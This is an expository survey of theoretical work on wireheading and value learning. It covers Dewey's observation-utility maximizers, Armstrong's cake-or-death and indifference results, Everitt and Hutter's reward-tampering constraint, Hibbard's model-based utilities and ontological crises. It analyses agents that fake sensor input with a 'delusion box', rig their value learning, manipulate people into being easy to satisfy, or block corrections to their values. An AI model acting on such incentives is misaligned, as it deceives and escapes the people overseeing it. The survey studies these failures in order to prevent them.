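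The probabilities in the inner sum are those the agent will hold at the end of the history, after seeing all the evidence in it. *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post on Dewey's paper, explains why with the example of a drone that delivers sandwiches. The drone does not know whether its customer is at home or at work, but it can find out before delivering. If a delivery to the right place is worth 1 and finding out subtracts 0.05, a drone that judged plans by its present beliefs would score either destination at 0.5 and finding out first at only 0.45. A drone that judges plans by the beliefs it will have after finding out scores that plan at 0.95, so it checks first.

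According to the same post, the inner sum in the formalism depends only on *h*′, so it is itself a utility function of the history. Every value learner is therefore an observation-utility maximizer with a complicated utility function. Value learning makes a goal easier to specify but does not widen the range of goals an agent can have. A mistake in the rules of evidence is also a mistake in the utility function, and the agent will exploit it like any other.

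Wyeth and Hutter studied general utility functions partly because people trying to align AI may want one that users can specify. They had to address how to value a history that breaks off, which some of AIXI's programs predict because they stop producing observations. A sum of rewards counts everything after the break as zero by default. In one example, a safe action brings a reward of 1, while a risky action has an equal chance of bringing 2 or ending the interaction. The agent discounts the first reward by half and each later one by half again. Always playing safe is then worth 1, and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. With a general utility function, the designer has to choose the value of a broken-off history, and therefore of the agent's own end.

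Wyeth and Hutter prefer to treat the break as ignorance about what comes next, and their agent assumes the worst possible continuation. When rewards are never negative and can be zero, this gives the same values as treating the break as death, because the worst continuation is a string of zeros. The two treatments differ for a vacuum cleaner that can only lose points, which would favor death because it ends the losses but would avoid the worst continuation. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify such pessimism.

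### Is every maximizer a reward maximizer?

Welch had a more basic objection to the draft. A machine that maximizes an expected value must contain hardware to calculate that value, so it can be thought of as two machines, one that calculates the value and another that picks actions to maximize it. The calculating hardware is part of the physical world, so a sufficiently intelligent agent could seize it just as it could seize a reward. On this view, observation-utility maximizers and value learners are reward maximizers that calculate the reward internally.

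Tim Tyler, who had started the thread about Dewey's draft, partly agreed. He thought such machines would probably wirehead unless their designers took special care, but he saw some advantage in moving the calculation inside the agent, because the designers could then build in the goal, whereas an agent rewarded from outside has to work out the goal from the signal. Hibbard stated the objection mathematically. If the reward is zero at every step but the last, and the last reward equals the utility of the history, a reward maximizer will behave exactly like an observation-utility maximizer.

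Dewey replied to Hibbard that a reward comes from the environment as part of the agent's observations, so nobody can define it to equal a mathematical quantity. Something in the world would have to compute the utility and send it to the agent, and the agent could interfere with that process.

Dewey's main reply was that an observation-utility maximizer judges its actions by its current utility function. A vacuum cleaner that scores a history by how clean the floor ends up might consider rewriting this function to return 1 whatever happens. After the rewrite it would stop cleaning, and its current function might score the resulting future with a dirty floor at 0.1, compared with 0.9 if it spent the afternoon cleaning. It therefore leaves the function alone, because the 1 that the rewritten function would return isn't part of the comparison.

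This answers Welch as far as the choice rule is concerned. In his picture of two machines, if the machine that picks actions uses the calculator to compare predicted futures, it has no motive to tamper with it. If it instead does whatever will make the calculator show a high number, it is a reward maximizer, whatever its designers intended. Dewey's equation specifies the first arrangement, but anyone building a physical machine has to make it work that way.

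Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call the principle "current-RF optimization" (RF stands for reward function) and credit Dewey, among others, with discussing it. They treat tampering with the function's inputs as a separate problem that needs its own solution. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent shows why, because it has a fixed utility function of its history, which makes it an observation-utility maximizer, and it still uses the delusion box.

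Dewey's answer to sensor tampering is that evidence of it should lower the agent's estimate of how well it is doing. An agent's own actions are part of its history, so if the robot tapes a photograph over its lens, the history will contain the taping as well as the spotless images that follow. Suppose the utility of a history is the probability, given everything in it, that the floor is clean. Spotless images from an uncovered lens might raise this probability from 0.3 to 0.95. After the taping, the images would look the same whether or not the floor was clean, so the probability would stay at 0.3.

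The answer assumes a well-designed utility function, one that scores the floor itself and uses the images only as evidence about it. To write such a function, the designer must know how the sensors work and every way they can mislead, including ways nobody has thought of yet. Tyler asked how to tell a system to maximize temperature itself rather than its perception of temperature. Dewey's equation allows a function that does this but gives no method for writing one.

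### Can an agent steer what it learns to value?

Welch was more impressed by the value learner and suggested a way to build one. Sensors in people's brains would measure their reward signals and broadcast them to robots, which would try to keep the signals high. He saw that the robots could also block the signals or generate fake ones. A value learner's evidence reaches the agent through the environment, just as a reward does, so the agent might tamper with it for the same reason.

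In a footnote, Dewey argued that a value learner cannot deliberately make a particular utility function more probable, as long as its beliefs about utility functions obey the axioms of probability. Similarly, someone who expects tomorrow's test results to make them, on average, more confident of an illness should already be more confident today.

This goes wrong in a small example where an agent has two possible goals, each with a probability of 0.5 of being the right one. Achieving the easy goal is worth 1 if it is the right one. Pursuing the hard goal is worth only 0.2 if it is the right one, because the agent can achieve little of it. Pursuing the wrong goal is worth nothing, and the agent has time for only one. Without advice, the agent pursues the easy goal, for an expected value of 0.5.

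Now the agent can consult one of two advisers. An honest adviser will say which goal is right, which gives the agent an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. A biased adviser always says "easy". If the agent would believe him, it expects 1, because it would become certain that the easy goal is right, so it chooses him over the honest adviser. If the agent's model accounts for his bias, his answer gives it no information, because he would say the same in either case. It would then pursue the easy goal with a 0.5 chance of being right and expects only 0.5, so it chooses the honest adviser.

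Both agents obey the axioms of probability. The credulous agent is certain that, if it asks the biased adviser, the easy goal will be the right one, and hearing the answer leaves that certainty unchanged. For any given action, the axioms require the agent's current belief to equal its expected later belief. They allow the probability of a goal to vary between actions, just as the probability of wet grass can depend on whether someone turns on the sprinkler.

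The footnote's argument therefore also depends on the assumption that the agent's actions do not influence which utility function is right. The value learner's equation does not impose this assumption. The designer chooses P(*U* | *h*′), and the equation allows a rule such as "whatever the adviser says is right." The incentive to manipulate therefore depends on the designer's update rule.

With a good rule, an agent has a reason to learn about its values. The honest adviser, for example, raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.6. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove more generally, within a standard theory of rational choice, that pausing to refine one's values has strictly positive expected utility under broad conditions.

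### Cake or death

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, worked out when a value learner has a motive to interfere with its own learning. In his example, named after an Eddie Izzard sketch, an agent assigns probability 0.5 each to a utility function that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which utility function is correct. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, with an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

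If the agent asks, it will bake a cake or cause three deaths, depending on the answer. Under its present, divided values, the cake scores 0.5 and the deaths 1.5, an average of 1. An agent that reasons this way does not ask, because asking could lead its later self to act on values that differ from its present ones. Under the values it will hold after hearing the answer, the outcomes score 1 and 3, an average of 2, so the agent asks. The value learner's equation uses these later values and so avoids the naive mistake of not asking.

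A subtler problem remains if the agent can predict that the answer will be "cake". Asking is then worth 1, but if its values stay divided until it hears the answer, not asking is still worth 1.5, so it chooses to remain ignorant. If it could instead make three cakes but cause only one death, it would sacrifice some utility to get the answer.

Armstrong traces such problems to the update rule. He complains that Dewey's paper mixes two things, the probability that a utility function is right in a particular world and its probability given the agent's evidence. He then proposes a condition that he calls "conservation of expected ethics". For every utility function *u* and every action *a*,

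expected P(*u* is right) after *a* = P(*u* is right) now

Dewey's footnote lacked this assumption. The assumption rules out the credulous agent, whose belief in the easy goal would rise from 0.5 to 1 whenever it asked the biased adviser. It still allows learning, because an honest answer moves the belief up or down with equal probability.

The condition is too weak, however, because it concerns only averages. Armstrong changes the example so that the agent can make three of one thing (the easy option) or one of the other (the hard option), but won't learn which is easy until just before it acts. It expects 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from making whatever is easy. A reliable source offers to tell it whether the right option is the easy one or the hard one. If the agent expects the answer to be "the hard one", it expects only 1 after hearing it, so it refuses to listen. Its average belief in cakes would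 have stayed at 0.5, but the answer would change what it believes about cakes given that cakes are easy.

Armstrong therefore strengthened the condition so that it also holds given any fact. An agent that meets it has no incentive to avoid learning anything, whether about values, the world or both. But he did not know how to build such an agent, and he suspected the condition might be too strong to be useful.

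His practical alternative is an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. When a signal tells it to switch from utility function *u* to *v*, its new utility becomes

*v* − (expected *v* if it switches) + (expected *u* if it does not switch)

A vacuum cleaner might expect 100 points from cleaning and 40 from polishing. If it switches from cleaning to polishing, it subtracts the 40 and adds the 100, so it expects 100 points whether or not it switches. It therefore gains nothing by blocking or provoking the signal. It acts only on *u* before the switch and only on *v* afterwards.

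This indifference has drawbacks. Before the switch, the robot would use up all the polish in the house to get the carpet very slightly cleaner, although it knows that it will soon care about polishing. An indifferent agent does not resist correction, but it may have no motive to preserve the machinery that updates its values, or it may build helpers that lack this machinery.

### Learning values from examples

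Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, shares Dewey's view of reward and wants a system's goals to concern outcomes in the world, but he focuses on what the system is taught rather than on its motives. He considers training it on examples of good and bad outcomes, much as programmers train an image classifier on labelled pictures. *New report* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents the paper as the last of six reports on the institute's research agenda.

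An agent that learns values from examples may learn the wrong ones. Soares retells a classic parable in which a program learns to pick out photographs of woods with hidden tanks. It does very well at first but fails on new pictures, because all the tank photographs were taken on a cloudy day and it has learned to recognize cloudy days. Similarly, a system that learns from examples of happy people might conclude that human-shaped objects that proclaim their happiness are valuable, and build animatronic dolls. A coherent update rule would not prevent this, because the agent would be following the evidence its designers gave it.

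Another difficulty arises when the agent's model of the world changes. Soares imagines a system meant to make diamond, which its programmers define by the bonds between carbon atoms. The system at first models the world as made of atoms, then discovers protons, neutrons and electrons. Its new model contains nothing labelled "carbon atom", so its utility function may count no diamond in any outcome. The system's behaviour would then depend on the small remaining probability that fundamental carbon atoms exist somewhere. Soares calls the task of finding the intended objects in a new model ontology identification.

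A system that learns from people could also change their preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Soares points out that a simple ban on influencing people would not work, because every question the system asks has some effect on the person who answers it. *Value learners & wireheading* suggests testing such designs by imagining that the agent has a button that rewrites human brains, and asking whether pressing it would have positive expected utility. Even a program that only flags handwritten 9s in a set of pictures could fail this test if it learns what to flag from people's corrections and could persuade them that every picture shows a 9.

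Finally, the agent might switch off its own learning. If it currently values animatronic dolls and predicts that more training would change those values, it has a reason to remove the part of its program that learns values. Soares wants agents to rate such actions poorly of their own accord, a property he calls corrigibility. He knew of no complete proposal for building such agents.

### Reward as evidence

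People can steer a reward-seeking agent simply by rewarding it, an advantage that Dewey's alternative gave up. Everitt and Hutter tried to keep this advantage in their 2016 paper, *Avoiding wireheading with value reinforcement learning*. Their agent treats a reward as evidence about which utility function is right. If it wins a game of chess and receives a reward of 1, it can infer that the right utility function gives a high value to winning.

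Treating the reward as evidence about the utility function is not enough to prevent wireheading. When the agent sees a reward of 1 in some state, it rules out every utility function that gives that state any other value, so its expected utility for the state is also 1. The same is true of any other reward. An unconstrained agent of this kind therefore values its actions exactly as an ordinary reward maximizer does, and it wireheads for the same reason.

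The paper illustrates this with a chess-playing agent that can reach a neutral position or lose. The agent assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function that scores a loss at −1, and 1/3 to one that scores a loss at 1. Both score the neutral position at 0. If the agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor to report a reward of 1, the evidence will fit only the function that favours losing, and the agent will be certain that losing is good. It therefore values this plan at 1 and chooses it over the neutral position, which is worth 0.

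Everitt and Hutter block the plan with a constraint on actions. The agent can predict a reward either from what its sensor will report or from its beliefs about which utility function is right. It may take an action only if the two predictions agree in every state that might result. With the sensor fixed at 1, the agent is certain that it will see a 1, but its beliefs about utility functions give that reward a probability of only 1/3 after a loss, so the constraint rules the plan out. Losing with an unmodified sensor is still allowed, but it is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

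For every action that passes the test, the agent's expected belief in each utility function stays where it was, as Armstrong's condition requires. The paper proves that the value of such an action reduces to

Σ B(*s* | *a*) · C(*u*) · *u*(*s*), summed over all states *s* and utility functions *u*

Here B(*s* | *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads to state *s*, and C(*u*) is the agent's belief in *u* before it sees the reward. The reward no longer appears, so the agent has nothing to gain by faking it. The designers also need not list the actions that count as tampering, which would be nearly impossible for an agent whose internal representations they could not read.

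Over many steps, a seemingly simpler agent that maximized this last expression directly would either keep the same beliefs about utility functions forever or maximize a different mixture of them after each lesson. In the latter case, its present self would have a reason to prevent the next lesson, which is the naive mistake from the cake example. The constrained agent has no such reason, because it judges its actions by the beliefs it will have after seeing the reward.

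*Avoiding wireheading with value reinforcement learning* also reports a small simulation with 20 states, which combine five situations in the world with four settings of the reward sensor: accurate, inverted, stuck at the worst reward and stuck at the best. An ordinary reward maximizer always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at the best reward. Under most settings of the simulation, only states with an accurate sensor passed the constrained agent's test.

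The result covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It also requires the designer to ensure that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor is accurate. In the simulation, two well-chosen states with an accurate sensor were enough to work out suitable beliefs about ten utility functions, but nobody had shown how to do this for an agent with an enormous range of possible utility functions. The constraint removes only the motive for tampering. In the neutral chess position, a sensor stuck at 0 would pass the test, because both utility functions predict a 0 anyway. Everitt and Hutter assume that a sensor will not break in this way unless the agent intends it.

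### Lessons that the learner cannot influence

Armstrong returned to the problem with Leike, Orseau and another colleague in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), which considers agents that learn a goal while already acting on it. In their example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine brings 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. The researchers call such a learning process riggable.

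An agent with a riggable process may harm itself by every standard it might adopt. Suppose the child has to give up 5 units of reward, whatever the career, to reach the mother instead of the father. Banking is then worth 5 and medicine −4, so both careers are worse than before. The child still makes this sacrifice, because the remaining 5 units from banking are more than the 1 unit it would get by asking the father.

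An unriggable process meets Armstrong's condition on averages, so no action shifts the expected result. Armstrong and colleagues show that such a process can still go wrong, using the example of an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black. Its goal is to win with whichever colour it gets, but before the toss it can press a button that reverses the goal. The probability that its goal will be a win for white is 0.5 whether or not it presses the button. The agent presses it, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong's stronger condition would exclude this process, because if the coin lands on heads, the goal depends on whether the agent pressed the button.

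In an uninfluenceable process, which is the safe kind, the right goal depends only on the environment, and the agent's actions only reveal it. For example, if the parents always agree, it doesn't matter which one the child asks. This definition makes exact the assumption missing from Dewey's footnote. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the converse holds in expectation if the set of possible environments is large enough.

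The same paper offers a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable by having the agent learn what it would have been taught if it had followed some fixed default behaviour. A robot vacuum cleaner might try to work out what its owner would have asked for if it had stayed in its charging dock. Flattering or misleading her would then gain it nothing, because she would not have heard it if the robot had stayed docked. But the robot can only estimate what she would have said, so the method relies on an accurate model of the owner and on a default that lets her express what she wants.

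## Hibbard's model-based utility functions

Dewey's observation-utility maximizer can value a clean floor more than the sight of one, but only if its utility function distinguishes the two. Hibbard proposed a way to write such functions. His agent first infers from its history what the world is probably like, then computes its utility from that inferred world instead of from its raw observations. He worked through two small examples in which such an agent could use a delusion box but doesn't.

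Hibbard took the idea from the way he cares about his dogs. As he wrote, he could not see them but was confident they were in the kitchen, and he believed they were resting because he could not hear them. Their happiness is one of his motives, and he judged it using a mental model of the house built from earlier observations. A film on television would give him false observations, but he knows that films are make-believe, so they do not change his model of the real world. By the same reasoning, a recording of contented dogs would not satisfy him, because he would learn nothing from it about his own dogs.

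### From history to model to utility

AIXI keeps every program consistent with its history. Hibbard's agent keeps only the most probable one. His programs can make random choices, and he has in mind standard models from machine learning such as dynamic Bayesian networks, which describe how a set of variables affect one another from one step to the next. The chosen model is

λ(*h*) = the program *q* with the highest P(*h* | *q*) · ρ(*q*)

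Here P(*h* | *q*) is the probability that *q* would produce the observations in *h* in response to the recorded actions, and ρ(*q*) is the prior weight, which is larger for shorter programs.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner's dust sensor reports either 1 or 0. A 10-bit program gives each reading a probability of 0.5, and a 13-bit program gives 1 a probability of 0.8. The programs fit the readings 1, 0, 1 almost equally well, giving them probabilities of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 and 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. The shorter program has eight times the prior weight, so the agent keeps it. After 100 readings, 80 of which were 1, the longer program fits more than 200 million times as well, so the agent switches to it.

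The chosen program, *q*₀, has internal states that stand for things in the world, including things the agent cannot see. A history usually leaves several sequences *z* of these states possible. The agent scores each sequence and averages the scores:

*u*(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*₀) · *u*₀(*h*, *z*), summed over all sequences *z*

If the robot values a clean bedroom and the bedroom door is shut, its model might give a probability of 0.7 that the floor is still clean and 0.3 that someone has walked in with muddy shoes. The utility of the history is then 0.7. Taping a photograph of a clean bedroom over the lens leaves the utility at 0.7 because the history records the taping, as in Dewey's answer to sensor tampering.

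Since *u*(*h*) is still a function of the history, this agent is formally one of Dewey's observation-utility maximizers. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent is one too, but it does use the delusion box. Hibbard points out that their agent computes utility from observations alone, whereas his also uses actions. An agent that ignored its own actions could not account for having covered the lens.

### A world with a hidden variable

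The world in the main example consists of three variables, *s*, *r* and *v*, each either true or false. They change at every step:

*s*ₜ = *r*ₜ₋₁ xor *v*ₜ₋₁ with probability 0.99, otherwise the opposite value

*r*ₜ = *s*ₜ₋₁

*v*ₜ = *r*ₜ₋₁

The expression *r* xor *v* is true when exactly one of the two variables is true. Without the random flips in *s*, the world would either stay false in all three variables for ever or cycle through seven configurations (1 stands for true and 0 for false):

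| Step | *s* | *r* | *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent has two observations, *o* and *p*, and four switches, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Switch *b* turns on the delusion box. When the box is off, *o* shows *s* and *p* shows *v*. When it is on, *o* and *p* show whatever the agent has set in *c* and *d*, respectively. Switch *a* is the agent's guess. The designer, who does not know what model the agent will learn, specifies a utility of 1 when *a* equals "the environment variable that is not observed" in *o* or *p*, and 0 otherwise. In this world, that variable is *r*.

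The agent begins with a training period, in which a separate utility function motivates it to learn its environment. With the box off, it sees a repeating sequence of seven pairs of observations. Two true-or-false variables have only four configurations, too few to distinguish seven positions. When the agent turns the box on for a few steps and then off again, the sequence usually resumes where it would have been if the box had stayed off, so the position must be stored somewhere outside the agent's observations. Hibbard wrote a short program that tried all 1,458 candidates of the shortest form that could produce such a sequence. The only matches were the true rules and the same rules with *v* xor *r* written in place of *r* xor *v*.

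The agent can still learn the wrong model by coincidence. If the random flips fell mostly on steps when the agent had set *a* to true, it might conclude that its guesses cause the flips. Hibbard argues that a long training period makes such errors very unlikely.

### What going blind costs

Once the agent has learned the model, it can guess *r* without seeing it, because *r* always takes the value that *s* had one step earlier, which the agent saw. With the box off, it therefore guesses correctly every time and gets a utility of 1 per step.

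Suppose it turns the box on at step *T* and leaves it on. Its guess at *T* is still certain to be right, because it saw *s* at *T* − 1. At *T* + 1 it needs the value of *s* at *T*, which it did not see. It can calculate that value from the variables at *T* − 1, but the calculation is wrong if a random flip occurred, so the guess is right with a probability of 0.99. As time passes, the guess depends on more and more flips that the agent could not observe. Two flips cancel out, so a guess that depends on *n* of them is right whenever an even number occurred, which has a probability of

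(1 + 0.98ⁿ)/2

The equations give the following figures:

| Step | Possible flips on which the guess depends | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| *T* | 0 | 1 |
| *T* + 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| *T* + 2 | 1 | 0.99 |
| *T* + 3 | 2 | 0.9802 |
| *T* + 4 | 3 | 0.9706 |
| *T* + 5 | 4 | 0.9612 |
| *T* + 70 | 40 | about 0.72 |

The expected utility falls towards 0.5, which is no better than tossing a coin. A single step with the box on reduces the agent's expected utility by 0.01, and the loss comes one step later. Ten steps in a row reduce it by about 0.34 in total. No setting of *c* and *d* changes *r*, so the agent gains nothing from the box and leaves it off.

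An agent in the same world whose utility is 1 whenever *o* is true would behave differently, because setting *b* and *c* to true gives it a utility of 1 at every step. With the box off, its long-run average utility is 0.5, since *o* is true half the time.

In Hibbard's other example, the agent has to predict a variable it observes. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent can predict it correctly on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average accuracy of 0.875. If it keeps the box on all the time, its accuracy falls to 0.5. But it needs to observe the variable only once every four steps, just after the new value appears, and loses nothing by using the box for the other three. The example therefore shows that the agent will not keep the box on all the time, but does not show that it will never use it.

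Hibbard's general explanation is that these agents must keep observing because they need sharper probabilities to maximize their utility. This holds for his examples, in which the agent scores by matching a variable, but an agent with a different goal may benefit from observing only if it can use what it learns. If a robot vacuum cleaner gives a probability of 0.5 that the bedroom is clean, it is equally likely to see a clean floor or a dirty one, so looking does not by itself change its expected utility. Looking helps if the robot can then clean a dirty room. If it can do nothing about the bedroom, it has no reason to look, though it also gains nothing by faking what it sees.

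### When observation stops being useful

Hibbard concedes that the incentive to observe disappears in a deterministic world. If *s* never flipped at random, an agent that knew the rules and the present state could calculate every later state. It would score 1 per step with the box on or off, so it would have no reason to use the box or to avoid it.

Although Hibbard counts our universe among the random environments, the choice of a single model makes the concession more serious. An agent that spreads its belief over many deterministic programs, as AIXI does, can still use each observation to learn which of them is true. If Hibbard's agent settles on one deterministic program, it plans as if that program were certainly correct and assigns no value to observations that could prove it wrong. Hibbard suggests that an agent in a realistic setting should keep learning after its training, perhaps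 by alternating between the two utility functions. During the learning periods, the model-based function no longer determines what the agent does, so the argument against the delusion box does not cover those periods.

The approach also needs an accurate model. In a 2013 note, Hibbard replied that inaccurate models cause much simpler failures than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a fair answer for errors that lead to wrong predictions, because experience can correct them if the agent survives. But an agent that predicts every observation correctly may still have attached its utility function to the wrong part of its model, and its observations will not expose that error.

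### Finding John Smith

A designer who knows the model in advance, as in chess, can write the utility function directly in terms of it. If the agent has to learn the model, the designer can only describe what the utility function is about and leave the agent to find it. Hibbard's example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent must find the part of its model that represents John Smith, and within it the part that represents his health. The description could include his name and address, photographs, recordings of his voice or tables of measurements. Hibbard assumes that the utility function contains an algorithm for matching descriptions to the model, but does not give its details.

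Such an algorithm could find no match, or several. The agent may then fail, or keep exploring for something that fits. Hibbard says that no one can define a model-based utility function without some knowledge of the environment. He adds that other utility functions have much the same problem, since a designer who relies on a reward signal must already know that it correctly specifies what the agent should do.

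A wrong match is worse than no match, because the agent keeps acting as if the match were correct. Suppose that in the second example the algorithm matches the description to the agent's observation of the variable instead of to the variable in the environment. The agent can then guess any value and set the delusion box to show it, which gives a utility of 1 at every step instead of 0.875. It uses the box even though its model of the world is accurate. A contributor to the discussion of *AGI will have learnt utility functions* describes the same failure in general terms. A learned utility function may come to depend on the sensor inputs instead of the things they track, and the resulting agent would pursue those inputs as consistently as AIXI does.

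Hibbard's examples make matching look easier than it is. Any good model has to include the variable *r*, because the agent sees its value one step later, when *v* takes that value. Other things that people care about may never affect the agent's observations. If dust under the sofa never affects what a vacuum cleaner observes, the shortest accurate model will leave it out, and there will be nothing in the model to match to a utility function about that dust.

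### When the model changes

Even a correct match may not last, because an agent that continues to learn may replace its model. In May 2011, a few months before the AGI-11 papers, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) called this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states or objects that a model recognizes. In de Blanc's example, an agent that learned classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, and the definition would then no longer apply to anything. Soares's diamond-maker, a later example, faces the same problem when it discovers that carbon atoms have parts.

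De Blanc proposed translating the utility function. The agent looks for a table φ that converts each state of the new model into a probability distribution over the states of the old one. It then scores a new state by the expected value of the old utility function under that distribution. To choose φ, it also constructs a table that converts old states into new ones. It converts a new state into old terms, uses the old model to predict the effect of an action, converts the prediction back, and compares the result with the new model's direct prediction. It tests the old model's predictions in the same way, and also compares the observations that the two models predict. It picks the pair of tables with the smallest total disagreement, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

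He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it sees whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs from random starting values, the ends of the new corridor corresponded to the ends of the old one, the new second position to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. The new middle position was split almost equally between the old second and third. The translated utility is 1 at the right-hand end and 0 elsewhere, which matches the agent's original goal.

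This goal is easy to translate because the agent can distinguish the right-hand end from every other position. If the goal had been the second position of the old corridor, the same table would give a utility of 1 to the second position of the new one and about 0.5 to the middle. It is hard to say whether these utilities are correct, because the original goal was not meant to cover a middle position. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and would take too much computation for large ones.

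An agent can avoid ontological crises if its utility depends only on its inputs, since those stay the same whatever model it adopts. De Blanc notes that AIXI does this, but he rejects the solution because a reward is only a proxy for the changes in the world that designers care about. Such a utility function also gives the agent a reason to fake its inputs. Defining utility over the modelled world removes that reason, but the function may then lose its meaning when the model changes. Hibbard accepts that the match between a description and the model may shift as an agent learns, but he gives no rule for keeping the description matched to the intended object.

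### Utility functions for AIXI

In late 2012, contributors to LessWrong tried to give AIXI a utility function. Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions* replaces AIXI's sum of rewards with a utility function of all its actions and perceptions, much as in Dewey's proposal. Heinisch, then a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, warned that "just" defining such a function hides the really hard question of how to recognize and describe the patterns that people value. One commenter added that the machine can use only sensory data to tell real utility from apparent utility, and that a superintelligent agent would be working to make the two differ.

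A month later, Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, moved the utility function inside AIXI's programs. A program that simulates a house determines the state of the bedroom floor as well as the camera image. Mennen's agent chooses the behaviour with the highest value of

Σ 2^(−|*q*|) · *U*(*q*, *y*), summed over all programs *q* consistent with the history

where *y* is the sequence of actions that the agent would take in the world *q*. The function *U* can examine everything that happens in that world, so fake images have no effect on the score. The agent has an unlimited lifetime, and Mennen proves that a best policy exists if *U* meets a continuity condition much like the one Wyeth and Hutter later used.

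Heinisch showed in *Save the princess* (2013) that the two versions can express the same preferences. Averaging Mennen's utility over the programs consistent with a history, weighted by their probabilities, turns it into a function of that history. Hibbard's formula does something similar with the possible states of a single model. Heinisch still leaned towards Mennen's version, because the average is harder to compute than the separate functions that go into it.

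The same post offers a proof that an agent with a well-specified utility function will not build a delusion box. But the proof assumes that the designers have identified every environment in which an action would build one and have assigned utilities accordingly, so they still have to solve the original problem. The post's title refers to a designer who writes a utility function for rescuing a damsel in distress and gets an agent that saves the princess in a Super Mario game.

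A commenter on *Save the princess* raised the deeper objection that if the real world is at least as complex as the agent, none of the agent's programs can be an exact copy of it. The utility function then scores approximations that the agent selected for predicting its inputs well, which does not guarantee that they represent what the utility function is about. The objection applies equally to Hibbard's agent, which chooses its model by the same standard. Mennen's approach also requires a function that can recognize a clean floor in any program, including programs that describe the world in terms no human has used. Hibbard has to find the floor in only one model, but he cannot know in advance which one.

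### Letting modelled people judge

Hibbard's later work replaced descriptions such as "John Smith is healthy" with the judgments of the people in the agent's model. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, a paper for the AGI-12 conference, he argued that people cannot write down their values accurately. He compared specifying values to translation, in which programs that learn from large samples of real language do better than programs built on linguists' rules. But learning human values requires a powerful AI, which is safe only if it already has those values.

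Hibbard's solution is to build two agents. The first only learns. It watches people for a set period and then reports the most probable model of what it has seen. It does not predict the effects of its report, so it has no incentive to distort the model. An accurate model has to include the effects of actions, so separate AI systems act in the world while the first agent watches. Hibbard assumes that these systems are safe and no more capable than people. The second agent uses the finished model to act.

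The paper also shows that the agent can find the most probable model in a finite number of steps, which the earlier paper had left unsolved. A program that lists the observed history is always available. If it is *n* bits long, no program longer than that can be more probable, so the agent only has to search programs of up to *n* bits. This search is still far too long to carry out, because the number of candidates doubles with every additional bit.

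Hibbard's acting agent scores a possible future by the present values of the people in its model. It simulates each person as they are now, shows them around the simulated future and asks for a rating between 0 and 1. It then averages the ratings, giving more weight to improvements for people with low ratings. If the agent instead asked people at the end of that future how satisfied they were, it could score highly by changing them until they were easy to satisfy, which is a form of wireheading with people as the reward channel. The agent also counts only people who exist when it starts, so it can't raise the score by creating new people who are easier to please.

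The paper also specifies that the agent judges future histories by the model it has learned so far. If it judged them by the model it would have by then, it might benefit from feeding itself years of consistent false images that led it to adopt a model in which all was well. Using its present model, the agent predicts that the images will be false and gives the plan no credit for them.

Hibbard offers no proof that this design avoids all unintended behaviour, but he claims that it will not cause human extinction, because every sane person would give extinction a rating close to the minimum. The claim relies on the simulated people noticing what is wrong with a future, but they explore only a short interval at the end of it. The agent therefore has an incentive to bring about futures that look good to them during that interval. This resembles the delusion box, except that the appearances have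 to satisfy the simulated people.

Fixing people's values at one moment creates another difficulty, because their values change. In his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, first released as a draft in 2014, Hibbard (2015) describes an inconsistency that can arise between an agent's utility function and its definition. The definition might require the agent to update its model of human values every year, while its utility function, based on this year's values, gives it a reason to prevent the update. Hibbard regards the manipulation of value learning that Armstrong studied as one case of this problem.

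In his 2015 paper on corruption of the reward generator, Hibbard tries to let values change without rewarding the agent for changing them. The utility function now has three arguments: the history from which the agent learned its model, the time when the people who judge are alive, and the history they judge. Hibbard applies it to an agent with limited resources that does not plan many steps ahead. The agent calculates how much utility followed each of its past actions, learns to predict these totals, and picks the action with the highest predicted total.

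For each past action, the agent calculates two ratings of the events that followed, one using the values people held just before the action and the other using their values at some later time. If the rating based on the later values is higher, people have become easier to please, and the action may count as corruption and receive a value of 0. Hibbard offers three tests for this, and the designer must choose one. The strictest allows no increase at any later time. Another allows increases if the average change is not positive, and the last gives more weight to later changes.

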